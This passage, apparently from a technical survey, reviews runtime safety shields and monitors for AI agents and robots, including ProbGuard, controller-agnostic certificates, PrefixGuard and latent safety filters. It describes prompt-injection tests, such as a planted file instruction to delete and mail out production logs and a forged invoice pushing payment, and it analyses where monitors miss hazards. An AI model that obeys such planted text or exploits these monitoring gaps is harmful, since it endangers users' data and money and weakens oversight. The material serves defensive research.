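Robots have a similar problem when they estimate their position from camera images. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) studies a system that guides an airplane along a taxiway. A neural network estimates the airplane's position, and the controller steers left, right or straight ahead.

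The method uses conformal calibration to turn each estimate into a set of possible positions that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield permits an action only if it would be acceptable in every position in the set. In the case study, the airplane was less likely to reach an unsafe state with this shield than with one that used a single estimate.

The intended guarantee covers one action at a time. With the chosen probability, the risk after the action stays below a limit λ if the controller makes the safest choices and has perfect perception from then on. This would follow directly if the calibration images came from the same distribution as the images in shielded runs, but the shield affects where the airplane goes and therefore what the camera records.

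Scarbro and colleagues also prove a limit on the risk over a whole run, but only for perfect perception. If the run starts in a safe state and the shield always has an action to permit, the risk over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, where λ is the limit per action. This has the same form as the formula for accumulated misses. With a limit of 5% per action, the risk over 20 steps can be as high as 64%.

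A fixed limit can leave the shield with no action to permit, even with perfect perception. Uncertain perception makes this more likely, since an action has to be acceptable in several possible positions. Scarbro and colleagues suggest handing control to a person when no action is permitted. Jansen and colleagues' relative threshold avoids the problem by always permitting the safest action, but that action may still be very dangerous.

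A labeler for *confirmed* could work the same way and return "yes", "no" or both. If the user's "fine, go ahead" could refer to either of two bills, the labeler should return both answers. The shield then holds the transfer, and the assistant can ask which bill the user meant. The method for unreliable labelers in the section on hybrid systems requires the designer to know which mistakes are possible, while calibration estimates them from labeled examples.

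## Predicting risk from an abstract state

To check the rule that no transfer may go out before a confirmation, a monitor only has to track whether the user has confirmed. To predict a violation, it has to track more. Suppose two runs are in the same abstract state, with mail read, nothing confirmed and no transfer waiting. In one run the assistant has opened a newsletter, and in the other a forged invoice that demands immediate payment. The check is correct in both, since neither run has broken the rule. But the assistant is far more likely to attempt an unconfirmed transfer in the second run, and a forecast based on this abstract state has to assign both runs the same risk.

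Checking a rule only requires features that separate histories that obey it from histories that break it, but forecasting also requires features that separate histories with different futures, as the Markov assumption requires. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a minimal example in which merging two states makes the next state and the reward depend on earlier history.

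*The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out that a designer can always restore the assumption by enlarging the abstract state. But if the abstract state grows to include the entire history, almost no state occurs twice, so past runs provide almost no data on what usually follows a given state.

### A Markov chain of an agent's behavior

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, present a monitor that forecasts violations from recorded runs. One of their examples is a household robot that must not stay out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The method has five steps:

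1. Take the predicates from the rule. Here they are "the stove is on", "the robot is in the kitchen" and "the robot has been away too long".
2. Declare which transitions between abstract states are possible. A car that has collided, for example, can't go on to a state in which it has reached its destination.
3. Record runs of the agent and count how often each abstract state follows each other one. The resulting table of probabilities is a *Markov chain*.
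4. Compute, for every abstract state, the probability that a run continuing from there never becomes unsafe.
5. While the agent runs, look up this probability for the current state, and intervene if it is below a threshold θ.

A rare transition may be missing from the recorded runs, so ProbGuard normally adds one to the count of every possible transition. Suppose four states can follow a given state, one of them unsafe, and the robot left the given state 20 times without ever going directly to the unsafe one. The chain then gives the unsafe transition a probability of 1/24, or about 4%, instead of zero.

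The fourth step amounts to solving a few equations. Here is a case with invented numbers. When the robot is in the kitchen with the stove on, it finishes and turns the stove off 70% of the time, and leaves the room 30% of the time. Once away, it returns in time in 80% of cases and stays away too long in the other 20%. Let k be the risk of a violation from the kitchen and a the risk from outside it. Then

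k = 0.3a and a = 0.8k + 0.2,

which gives k ≈ 7.9% and a ≈ 26.3%. The probability of staying safe is about 92% in the kitchen and 74% outside it. With θ = 0.9, the monitor intervenes when the robot leaves the room, before it has broken the rule.

ProbGuard can intervene by ending the run or by adding a warning to the agent's prompt. The warning includes the rule, the current state, and the risky transition with its probability. It doesn't block anything, so the agent can ignore it.

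A forecast needs more memory when a rule has a deadline. One traffic rule requires a car to start moving within 10 seconds after the light turns green and the way is clear. A monitor can't tell from the color of the light how long the car has been waiting, so Wang and colleagues add a countdown to the abstract state.

### Warning times and lost tasks

They tested the driving version on Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written code. In each of seven scenarios the car eventually broke a rule. The table gives the average warning time in seconds, with the false alarm rate on separate safe runs in the last row:

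| Rule | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Stop at a red light | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| Stop at a red light | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| Stop at a red light | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| Don't collide | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| Don't collide | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| Yield in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| *False alarms on safe runs* | 0% | 75% | 100% |

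The longest warnings came from a threshold at which the monitor also flagged every safe run, so they are of little use. At the only threshold without false alarms, the warning came less than a second ahead in three of the seven scenarios. In the other four, it came 6 to 16 seconds ahead, which is often enough time to brake.

The household agent was GPT-4o-mini, working on tasks from a benchmark of household hazards:

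| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| End the run, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| End the run, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| End the run, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| End the run, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest setting nearly eliminated unsafe runs but reduced completed tasks by more than four fifths. Warning the agent did better on both measures than ending runs at θ = 0.5. It still left about one run in seven unsafe, which may be acceptable for a robot that could burn food but not for an assistant that sends money.

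Each chain came from only 30 runs. Wang and colleagues calculate that estimating the probability of staying safe to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence would take 185 to 1,016 runs for driving and 530 to about 100,000 for the household tasks. The results suggest that a rough chain can give useful warnings, but they don't show that its probabilities are accurate. More runs would not correct a poor choice of predicates. The researchers note that their statistical guarantee covers sampling error but not an abstraction that violates the Markov assumption.

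### What a new agent does to the chain

ProbGuard's chain combines the agent's choices with the environment's responses:

P(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a)

Here π(a | s) is how often the recorded agent chose action a in state s. A different agent has a different π, so the chain does not describe that agent.

Suppose a new model controls the robot in the stove example and leaves the kitchen 60% of the time instead of 30%. The true probability of staying safe from the kitchen falls from 92% to 77%. The old chain still gives 92%, so a monitor with θ = 0.9 doesn't intervene there.

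Wang and colleagues describe ProbGuard as policy-agnostic because it makes no assumption about how the agent chooses its actions, and the method works for Apollo as well as for a language model. But each chain describes the agent that produced the runs. The household forecasts apply to GPT-4o-mini with a particular prompt, so a developer who changes the model or the prompt needs new runs.

The choice of features can also depend on the agent. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) distinguish abstractions that preserve how the environment changes, those that preserve the value of each action, and those that preserve only what one agent would choose. Each kind can discard more than the one before it. The researchers look for a short summary of the history that keeps one fixed agent about as successful as it was with the full history,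 but a different agent might need something the summary leaves out.

One response is to keep updating the model. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a monitor that learns a Markov decision process while the agent works, so it estimates the outcomes of each action separately from the agent's choice among actions. The prototype watches a program-repair agent and estimates, for example, the chance of a successful fix and the expected number of further attempts. But updating helps only after the new behavior has appeared in the data, which is too late if that behavior is an irreversible payment.

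### A bound for every agent behind the shield

In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) estimate only how the environment responds to each action. Instead of modeling the agent, they assume it always takes the most dangerous action the shield permits.

Their abstraction map turns the transcript into the truth values of a few predicates, such as "the agent has write access". Actions are types of tool call, and a designer can split a type by its arguments, for instance into deletions inside and outside a protected directory. The guarantee depends on these assumptions:

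- *Markov assumption.* The abstract state and the action determine the probabilities of the next abstract state, and these probabilities stay the same over time.
- *Irreversible harm.* A run that reaches an unsafe state stays there.
- *Safe stop.* From any other state, the agent can halt and hand over to a person, and this is always safe.
- *Same response to every agent.* The probabilities don't depend on which agent chose the action.
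- *Known outcomes.* For every state and action, the designer has listed all the abstract states that could come next. Listing too many only loosens the bound, while leaving one out invalidates it.

The shield also needs correct labels, since it reads nothing except the predicates.

This Markov assumption is weaker than ProbGuard's because it covers only the environment. If the forged invoice affects only what the assistant proposes, it no longer violates the assumption, since the bound allows for any permitted proposal.

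The requirement that every agent get the same response is harder to meet for the payment assistant. Whether a user confirms a payment may depend on how the assistant words the request, and a more persuasive model may get more confirmations. A designer can allow for this by assuming that the probability of confirmation could take any value, but this loosens the bound.

### From logs to a worst case

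The method needs only logs of an agent at work. These logs have a statistical problem: earlier results influence which actions the agent tries again, so the number of observations depends on the outcomes. For example, an agent might stop using a tool after its first failure. Baheri and Wei therefore fix a number n for every state and action before they look at the logs, and use exactly the first n outcomes. If the logs contain fewer than n, the method allows every listed outcome to have any probability.

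For the other pairs, it builds a *confidence set* around the observed frequencies. The set contains all probabilities within a distance β, where

β = √( (2/n) · ln( (2ᵏ − 2) · R / δ ) ).

Here k is the number of possible outcomes, R is the number of state–action pairs whose outcome is uncertain, and δ is the accepted chance that at least one of the sets is wrong. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities, so moving a probability of 0.01 from one outcome to another gives a distance of 0.02.

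Suppose an action caused harm in 1% of 4,000 observations and changed nothing in the rest. With two outcomes, 20 uncertain pairs and δ = 0.05, β is about 0.058. The worst case moves β/2 of the probability to the harmful outcome, which raises the probability of harm from 1% to 3.9%.

*Robust value iteration* then extends the worst case to a whole run. Let V₀(s) be 1 if s is unsafe and 0 otherwise. For h steps, the bound in a state that is neither unsafe nor halted is

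Vₕ(s) = max over permitted actions a, max over q in the confidence set, of Σ q(s′) · Vₕ₋₁(s′).

If the agent can repeat the action from the example ten times, the bound reaches about 33%, while the observed frequency alone would give 9.6%. A shield with a 5% limit would have to forbid the action in at least some states.

By the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the logs, no agent behind the shield has a higher risk than this bound. The proof is by induction on the number of steps left. With no steps left, the bound is exact. With h steps left, an agent's risk is an average over the actions it might choose, and an average can't exceed its largest term. The true probabilities lie within the confidence sets, so the largest term can't exceed the bound.

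Replacing the language model therefore doesn't require a new calculation. The tools, permissions, predicates and definition of harm have to stay the same.

To find a shield, the main algorithm starts by permitting everything, then forbids one action in one state at a time until the bound is within the limit. It gives priority to actions that the task rarely needs and whose removal reduces the risk a lot. The search always succeeds because a shield that permits only halting meets the limit, though the result may be useless.

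On a small grid with known probabilities, the resulting shield had a certified risk of 7.2%, while the exact worst case was 0.9%. The researchers repeated the process with 100 sets of logs at each of two sample sizes, and the bound held every time. The main drawback was that the method was cautious. The shield for the first test forbade about half of all state–action pairs, but it would have forbidden a quarter if the method could have used every observation instead of only the first n.

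### A hazard that never appeared in the logs

A second environment is closer to the payment assistant. An agent works in a simulated file system and has to change a production file after getting confirmation. It can cause harm in two ways. It can get write access to production before the confirmation and then write or delete there, or it can delete files elsewhere and then send a message. Baheri and Wei recorded 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that never did either, and built five shields from the same logs:

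| Shield | Certified risk | Risk with the most harmful agent | State–action pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid anything seen fewer than 10 times | none | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimate | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Observed frequencies taken as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Certificate for the recorded agent only | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Robust method | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

Two shields certified zero risk and then failed completely. Taking the frequencies as exact meant treating events that were never observed as impossible. The certificate for the recorded agent was correct for that agent, but it didn't forbid any actions, so a different agent could take either harmful route.

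The robust method forbade about 4 of the 96 pairs. It needed no examples of harm because the designers had listed harm as a possible outcome. It cannot account for a hazard that nobody thought to list.

With all five shields, the scripted agent completed 99% of its tasks, even when 80% of the pairs were forbidden. This is a poor measure of how much a shield hinders an agent, since a ban on unfamiliar actions hardly affects an agent that only repeats familiar ones.

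The researchers then put seven controllers behind one shield of the robust kind without refitting it. One was the scripted agent, and the others were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each at two settings for randomness. Every controller ran 150 episodes, and in 39 of them a file contained a planted instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. The table gives the results for the five controllers that the paper reports in detail. The models ran at temperature 0 unless the table says otherwise:

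| Controller | Unsafe without shield | Unsafe with shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| 7 billion, temperature 1 | 21.3% | 0% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

None of the 1,050 shielded episodes ended unsafely. With 95% confidence, the average unsafe rate is at most 0.29%, and the rate for any one controller is at most 2%.

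The 7-billion-parameter model at temperature 0 acted unsafely only when attacked, but 31 of the 39 attacks on it succeeded without the shield. With the shield on, only the 39 planted deletions were blocked. The 3-billion-parameter model kept trying to get write access too early. When the shield refused, the model went back for the confirmation it had skipped, so it completed more tasks with the shield than without it. The 1.5-billion-parameter model kept trying the same forbidden call until the shield halted it.

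These results agree with the theorem, but they are an easy test of its assumptions. The researchers built the sandbox themselves, so they had exact labels and could list every outcome. A real file system offers more ways to cause harm, and a more capable agent is more likely to find one that is missing from the list.

### Testing the Markov assumption

Baheri and Wei test the Markov assumption on logs. For each pair of abstract state and action, they group the logged occurrences by the abstract state just before. If the assumption holds, the next state should have the same probabilities in every group. They use a likelihood-ratio test to check whether the groups differ by more than chance, and correct for testing many state–action pairs.

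To find out whether the test can detect a defect, they removed the predicate that records the confirmation. The same write to production could then be authorized in one history and harmful in another, with nothing in the abstract state to tell them apart. The test rejected the assumption for 4 of the 7 pairs it could examine:

| Predicates | Sorted by | Pairs tested | Pairs rejected | Largest difference | 95% limit for chance |
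|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | previous state | 15 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Complete | previous state and action | 16 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| Without confirmation | previous state | 7 | 4 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Without confirmation | previous state and action | 7 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.37 |

The differences use the same distance as the confidence sets. The last column shows how large a difference to expect when the history has no effect, estimated by shuffling the groups at random.

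A rejection reveals that a predicate is missing. Passing doesn't prove that the set of predicates is complete, because the test can examine only state–action pairs with enough data and can't detect the influence of an event further back than the context used for sorting. If the assistant read a planted instruction 20 steps ago and a tool now responds differently because of it, the previous state may contain no trace of the cause. Sorting by more history doesn't solve the problem, because the groups become too small. On the grid, the test could examine 160 pairs when it sorted by the previous state, but none when it also used the previous action.

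*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that a Markov chain can predict how long agent runs take and still be wrong about how they unfold. It fits chains to agent runs and checks them in two ways. The weaker check compares the predicted and observed number of steps to success. The stronger one tests whether a chain that remembers the last two states fits enough better to justify its extra parameters. On 15 simulated datasets in which the next state depended on the last two, the weaker check accepted the simpler chain every time, and the stronger one rejected it every time.

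That paper's pipeline also accepted chains for seven agent frameworks, but those runs were simulated from the fitted chains themselves, so they can't show that real agents satisfy the assumption, as the paper acknowledges.

A designer who adds a predicate after a failed test also needs fresh logs for the certificate, because the theorem doesn't cover using the same data to choose the abstraction and to certify it.

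### The price of hidden history

Baheri and Wei also calculate what a violation of the Markov assumption costs. Let η be the largest distance between the next-state probabilities after any two histories with the same abstract state and the same action. If η is zero, the assumption holds exactly. Otherwise, widening every confidence set by η restores the guarantee, and over T steps this adds at most

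½ · T · η

to the bound. At each step, hidden history can move at most η/2 of the probability from the safest outcome to the most dangerous one. Since risks lie between 0 and 1, this raises the bound by at most η/2 per step.

The sandbox has T = 10. Without the confirmation predicate, the first measured difference was 0.18, which would add 0.9 to the risk bound. A shield with a certified risk of 5% would then guarantee only that the risk is at most 95%. The other measured difference, 0.63, would add more than 3, making the bound useless because risk can't exceed 1.

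If the designer can accept an addition of 0.05, η must be at most 0.01. That means no hidden fact in the history can change the probability of any outcome by more than half a percentage point.

Such a small value is very hard to verify. By the inequality behind the confidence sets, estimating the probabilities of just two outcomes to within a distance of 0.01 takes about 74,000 observations at 95% confidence, and a designer would need that many for each history they want to compare. Even with the complete predicates, the sandbox test measured 0.08. Chance alone could easily produce that value, but entering it in the formula would still add 0.4.

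The formula requires the largest difference over all possible histories, but the test finds only the largest among the groups compared. Different choices of groups gave 0.18 and 0.63 for the same defective abstraction. Baheri and Wei therefore treat η as a tolerance that the designer declares. In practice, the formula is most useful as a reason to prefer short tasks and predicates that make the environment's response nearly certain.

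### Blocking changes what the agent does next

The bound covers every agent, including those that react to being blocked. If a model tries something else after a refusal, the shield checks that call too. But the bound applies only to harm. The number of harmless calls the shield will block and the number of tasks the agent will still complete depend on how the agent reacts to being blocked, and logs recorded without a shield don't contain those reactions.

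Ray's Proposition 2 proves this with two systems that each propose two actions. In both systems, the first action is a violation with probability q, and the second is harmless if the shield allows the first. If the shield blocks the first, the second is harmless in system A but is a violation with probability p in system B. The judge gives every action the same score.

Logs recorded without a shield are identical for the two systems, because they never contain a block. Now suppose the shield must never miss a violation. It has to block the first action in both systems, and in B it has to block the second as well. The expected number of harmless actions it blocks is

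1 − q in system A, and (1 − q) + (1 − p) in system B.

With q = 0.1 and p = 0.2, the value is 0.9 in A and 1.7 in B. A designer cannot determine from the logs which value to expect, however many runs they contain.

If the designer does have a finite model of how the agent reacts, Ray's Theorem 3 gives the best possible trade-off between risk and false blocks as the solution of a linear program. The best shield needs to choose at random between at most two fixed strategies, once at the start of each run. In each strategy, the shield blocks an action that is a violation with probability p if

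λp − w(1 − p) ≥ Γ,

where λ is the cost of a miss, w is the cost of a false block, and Γ is how much more the rest of the run is expected to cost after a block than after permission. Suppose λ is 10, w is 1 and p is 0.2. The left side is then 1.2. Blocking is worthwhile if the agent accepts the refusal, so that Γ is zero, but not if a refusal leads to trouble with an expected cost of 1.5.

The shield may also have to remember its own decisions. Ray works through a model in which a blocked agent makes a second proposal. The judge gives this proposal the same score every time, but the probability that it is a violation is 60% if the blocked proposal had a high score and 2% if it had a low one. With the risk limited to 5%, a shield that remembers the first score blocks 0.55 harmless proposals per run on average. A shield that uses only the current score and the step number blocks 0.86, and one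 with a single fixed threshold blocks 1.14. A good abstract state therefore has to include the scores of blocked proposals, because they affect what happens next.

To measure reactions in practice, Ray ran a 7-billion-parameter agent on AgentDojo with and without a shield, for 949 episodes in each condition:

| Judge in the shield | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
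| None | 45 | 0% | 25.4% |
| 3 billion parameters | 4 | 78% | 18.0% |
| 7 billion parameters | 30 | 12% | 24.3% |

The smaller judge stopped most attacks, but it did so by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. On the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a shield, it blocked 85% of calls and reduced the share of tasks completed from 26.4% to 16.3%. The larger judge had a higher threshold and interfered much less, but its effect on attacks was not statistically significant.

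Ray then repeated 389 of the episodes and compared each one with and without the shield. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the shield, and 5 only with it. With the larger judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with the shield as proof that blocking led the agent into new ones.

Some of these reversals may be due to chance, however. On the same 389 episodes, 45 attacks succeeded against the agent without a shield in the first experiment and 38 in the second, so outcomes varied between runs even when nothing was blocked. Comparing two sets of runs without a shield would show how many reversals to expect from chance alone.

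A shield can raise or lower the number of tasks an agent completes. Blocking made Ray's agent complete fewer tasks, but it helped the 3-billion-parameter model in the file-system sandbox complete more. A developer has to run a particular agent with the shield on to find out how it affects that agent's work.

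## Learning the features from data

ProbGuard and the certificates of Baheri and Wei start from features that a person has named. A designer can name the feature *confirmed* for the payment assistant, but may not know which tool calls, error messages and replies tend to precede a failure. A program can instead learn features from recorded runs with known outcomes. The features it finds may have no simple description, which makes it harder to state what the monitor checks.

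### Event types trained to predict failure

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, train a monitor on runs that carry only one label each, success or failure. It processes every step of a run in three stages:

1. A parser turns the step into a record with seven fields, including the tool, arguments, result and status. A language model proposes the parser once, from twelve sample steps, and plays no part while the monitor runs.
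2. A program converts the record into a list of weighted word frequencies, and a small neural network sorts it into one of 16 event types (32 for one benchmark).
3. A recurrent network, which updates a fixed-size memory after each event, estimates the probability that the run will fail within the next H steps.

With H = 3, the correct answer is "yes" at the last four steps of a failed run and "no" everywhere else. Training adjusts both networks together, so two steps get the same type if treating them alike helps the prediction, even if they use different tools.

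Huang and colleagues score the monitor by the area under its precision–recall curve, which is high if the monitor assigns higher risk to the moments shortly before a failure than to other moments. Using event types slightly reduces this score. A recurrent network that read the word frequencies directly scored 0.4 to 2.4 points higher out of 100, depending on the benchmark. But a short list of event types makes it possible to build a finite automaton, which a person can follow step by step.

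### Merging histories with similar risk

The method first arranges all recorded event sequences in a tree. Each node stores the number n of histories that end there and the share r of them that failed within H steps. Like dynamic shielding, the method then merges nodes that look alike, but here this means that their risks are close:

|r₁ − r₂| ≤ 1.36 · (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂)

The same condition must hold after every event that can follow both nodes. Suppose two nodes have risks of 20% and 30%. With 400 histories each, the allowed difference is 13.6 percentage points, so the nodes pass this check. With 10,000 each, it is 2.7 points, so they are not merged. Two nodes may therefore be merged because their histories are equally risky, or only because there are too few examples to detect a difference.

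The researchers used about 62,000 recorded runs from four benchmarks and several values of H. The automata had 5.0 to 32.3 states on average, depending on the setting, and kept 90.9% of the recurrent network's score. For alarms, they set a threshold that should flag at most 10% of successful runs. These are the results for H = 3:

| Benchmark | States | Network's score | Automaton's score | Failed runs the network flagged | Failed runs the automaton flagged |
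|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 23.7 | 0.836 | 0.776 | 51.4% | 0% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 14.0 | 0.699 | 0.638 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| SkillsBench (mixed tasks) | 10.0 | 0.591 | 0.506 | 74.1% | 38.7% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 17.7 | 0.556 | 0.398 | 96.4% | 96.3% |

Averaged over all values of H, the share of failed runs that the network flagged ranged from 56.1% on WebArena to 93.0% on τ²-Bench. On τ²-Bench, it also flagged 10.8% to 13.1% of successful runs, exceeding the nominal 10% limit.

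The WebArena automaton keeps most of the network's score but never raises an alarm, a problem that the 90.9% average does not reveal. Between 11% and 46% of the successful calibration runs passed through its riskiest state, so an alarm there would break the 10% limit.

### Task failure and rule violations

PrefixGuard predicts whether a benchmark will mark the task as failed, not whether the agent will commit a safety violation. A payment assistant that gives up fails the task without breaking the user's rule. If it pays the right bill without asking, it completes the task but breaks the rule.

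Huang and colleagues measured the difference between failing a task and breaking a rule on 359 runs of retail agents. They wrote five rules, one of which required refunds to go to the original payment method or the owner's gift card. Of the 265 successful runs, 21 broke at least one rule, as did 19 of the 94 failed runs. A perfect predictor of task failure would have missed the 21 successful runs that broke a rule. To check the rules, the researchers had to go back to named facts from the tool calls.

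The learned types are a poor basis for such rules because they have no fixed meaning. In another test, the researchers labeled the types by hand as "read", "write" or neither, and required a read between any two writes. In one phone-support run, a single "write" type covered both rebooting the phone and testing whether it could send picture messages, so the monitor counted the harmless test as a second write and reported a violation. Between these two steps, the agent had changed the phone by toggling mobile data and enabling roaming, but the types for those actions weren't labeled "write".

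Retraining also changes the types. In one run where the agent kept refusing to act, two versions of the automaton, trained from different random starting points, raised an alarm at the first step, and a third raised one only at the end.

### Safety filters inside a learned world model

Robots that work from camera images have the same need for features nobody can easily write down. A spilled bag of candy is obvious in a picture but hard to define through positions and speeds. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, build a filter for such cases from three learned parts:

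- A *world model* compresses the images into a list of numbers, the *latent state* z, and predicts the next latent state f(z, a) after an action a.
- A classifier ℓ, trained on labeled images, gives z a negative value if a failure has already happened.
- A value function V gives z a negative value if a failure is unavoidable, whatever the robot does.

The value function satisfies

V(z) = min( ℓ(z), max_a V(f(z, a)) ).

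This is the same as the winning-region computation for shields in reinforcement learning, except that it produces a margin instead of a yes or no. In one experiment, the latent state has 544 numbers, which is too many dimensions to divide the space into cells, so the researchers approximate V by reinforcement learning inside the world model. The filter overrides any action that would bring V below a threshold.

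In one simulation, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In an unsafe run, the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen. V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. The filter reduced the share of runs with a toppled block from 36% to 20%. On a real robot with a controller trained on bad grasps, the filter reduced candy spills from 11 of 15 runs to 4, and in 3 of those 4 only one piece spilled.

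Gaps in the training data caused both false alarms and missed failures. When the data for a simulated car contained no right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid a crash. A filter trained on red Skittles bags also worked for green and purple ones, but failed to prevent spills with two kinds of M&M's, which come in stiffer bags. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) therefore also treats an action as unsafe when the world model is too uncertain about its result. This helps only if the model's uncertainty rises in unfamiliar situations.

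Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their practical system has no formal guarantee, because errors in the three learned parts can combine.

### What the latent state leaves out

A latent state can also lack information needed for safety. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested this with a robot that had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before it passed 72°C. A filter with both color and infrared cameras succeeded in all 20 trials. With only the color camera, the filter failed to lift the pan in 85% of trials.

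The researchers then trained a world model that received only color images but had to predict the infrared ones as well. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though earlier and at less consistent temperatures. The extra training taught the robot that lifting the pan helps, but the temperature still wasn't visible in the color images.

In a second task, a robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Kim and colleagues calibrated the filter threshold to let through about 12% of spills. With a full bottle, the robot spilled rice in 14% of trials, whether the filter used only a camera or also a touch sensor. With an empty bottle, the filter with touch allowed 60% of the harmless pours and the camera-only filter allowed 18%. Calibration limited the missed spills for both filters, but the camera-only filter had less information about whether the bottle was full, so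 it blocked more harmless pours.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) divides latent states and actions into cells and computes the *overlap*, the share of safe examples whose cell also contains an unsafe one. By the mixed-group argument, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of safe examples to catch every unsafe example in the data.

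They compared three ways of using safety labels in a simulated maze, where a ball has to avoid walls and a block that only the camera shows. All three filters had thresholds calibrated to miss about 2% of unsafe actions:

| What the safety labels train | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier on top of a finished world model | 96–97% | 30.2% | 39% |
| The world model itself | 94–96% | 31.8% | 32% |
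| A separate encoder | 44–46% | 16.1% | 72% |

The trained filters refuse less than the overlap because they can make different decisions within the same cell. The overlap also depends on cell size. Doubling the number of cells reduced the separate encoder's overlap to 37%. The overlap is therefore useful for comparing encoders at the same resolution, but it is not a property of the encoder alone.

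The 2% limit also applies only to the average over all unsafe actions, which can hide a serious weakness on one kind. The filter on the finished world model missed 15.3% of the unsafe actions that involved the block, while the separate encoder's filter missed 2.9%. Most unsafe actions involved walls, and the world model's filter could judge their danger from the ball's position and speed.

A world model can make perfect predictions and still be useless for safety. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) proves this with an example system whose state is two numbers, x₁ and x₂, of which the encoder keeps only x₁. The hidden x₂ never affects x₁, but the system becomes unsafe when x₂ is large. If x₂ starts at zero, it stays there and the run is safe. If it starts slightly above zero, it grows on its own until the run becomes unsafe. The latent states and actions are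 the same in both runs, so no monitor that reads only those can tell the runs apart. If the hidden quantity can reduce safety only by a limited amount, a designer can add that amount to the filter's margin.

### A guardrail that replaces the agent's action

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues apply the same value function to agents that read and write text. They fine-tune a one-billion-parameter language model to estimate V from a text description of the situation. If the agent's proposed action is too risky, their guardrail, ReGuard, substitutes its own. The designer defines failure by its effect, such as a shopping cart that exceeds the budget at checkout.

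One shopping task shows why such a guardrail has to look ahead. The cart held seven items worth $469.89, the budget was $50, and the agent could remove only five items before checkout. An unguarded Llama agent first removed items for $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. Failure was then unavoidable, because the two cheapest remaining items cost $34.00 and $16.99, or $50.99 together. A guardrail that checked only the next action would have allowed the agent to remove the $14.47 item. With ReGuard, the final cart cost $40.94.

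ReGuard stayed within budget on seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. The unguarded Llama models did so on four or five. Eight carts is a small sample, so this is weak evidence for the method.

The driving tests are more informative. ReGuard steered a simulated car using text descriptions and reached the goal in 77.3% of runs, compared with 85.2% for a controller with access to the exact state and 39.5% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. The car crashed or left the road in 18.8% of ReGuard's runs. ReGuard's main weakness was overconfidence, as it detected only 56% of the proposed actions after which its own recovery would fail.

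The same guardrail, without retraining, also improved the success rates of three Llama agents of different sizes. A monitor trained to recognize only immediate collisions did much worse, even when Pandya and colleagues paired it with a good recovery strategy, because it raised the alarm too late for recovery.

In a third test, the guardrail advised a simulated driver in plain sentences. It raised the success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%, and from 26.4% to 41.6% for a driver who responded only to urgent warnings. The researchers supplied the correct steering direction, so this tested whether the guardrail could persuade the driver, not whether it could choose the right direction itself.

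The training requires a simulator that reports the consequences of each action, and it must be repeated whenever the definition of failure changes. A simulated bank is feasible for the payment assistant, but the simulator would also have to produce the emails that a future attacker might write.

### Monitoring a network's activations

A monitor can also read a neural network's *activations*, the numbers the network computes internally. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2020) gave an early method for image classifiers in *Outside the Box*. They record the activations of one layer for training images the network classifies correctly, and group similar ones within each class. For every group, they store the lowest and highest value of each neuron, and these ranges form a box. When the network assigns a new image to a class, the monitor raises an alarm if the activations lie outside all of that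 class's boxes.

The grouping matters because a box also contains combinations of values that never occurred. If two neurons were either both near 0 or both near 1, a single box would accept 0 for one and 1 for the other, while two small boxes would not. Checking a box takes only two comparisons per neuron. But the method detects only whether activations are unfamiliar, so it can miss a familiar kind of mistake that falls inside a box and flag a harmless new image that falls outside all of them.

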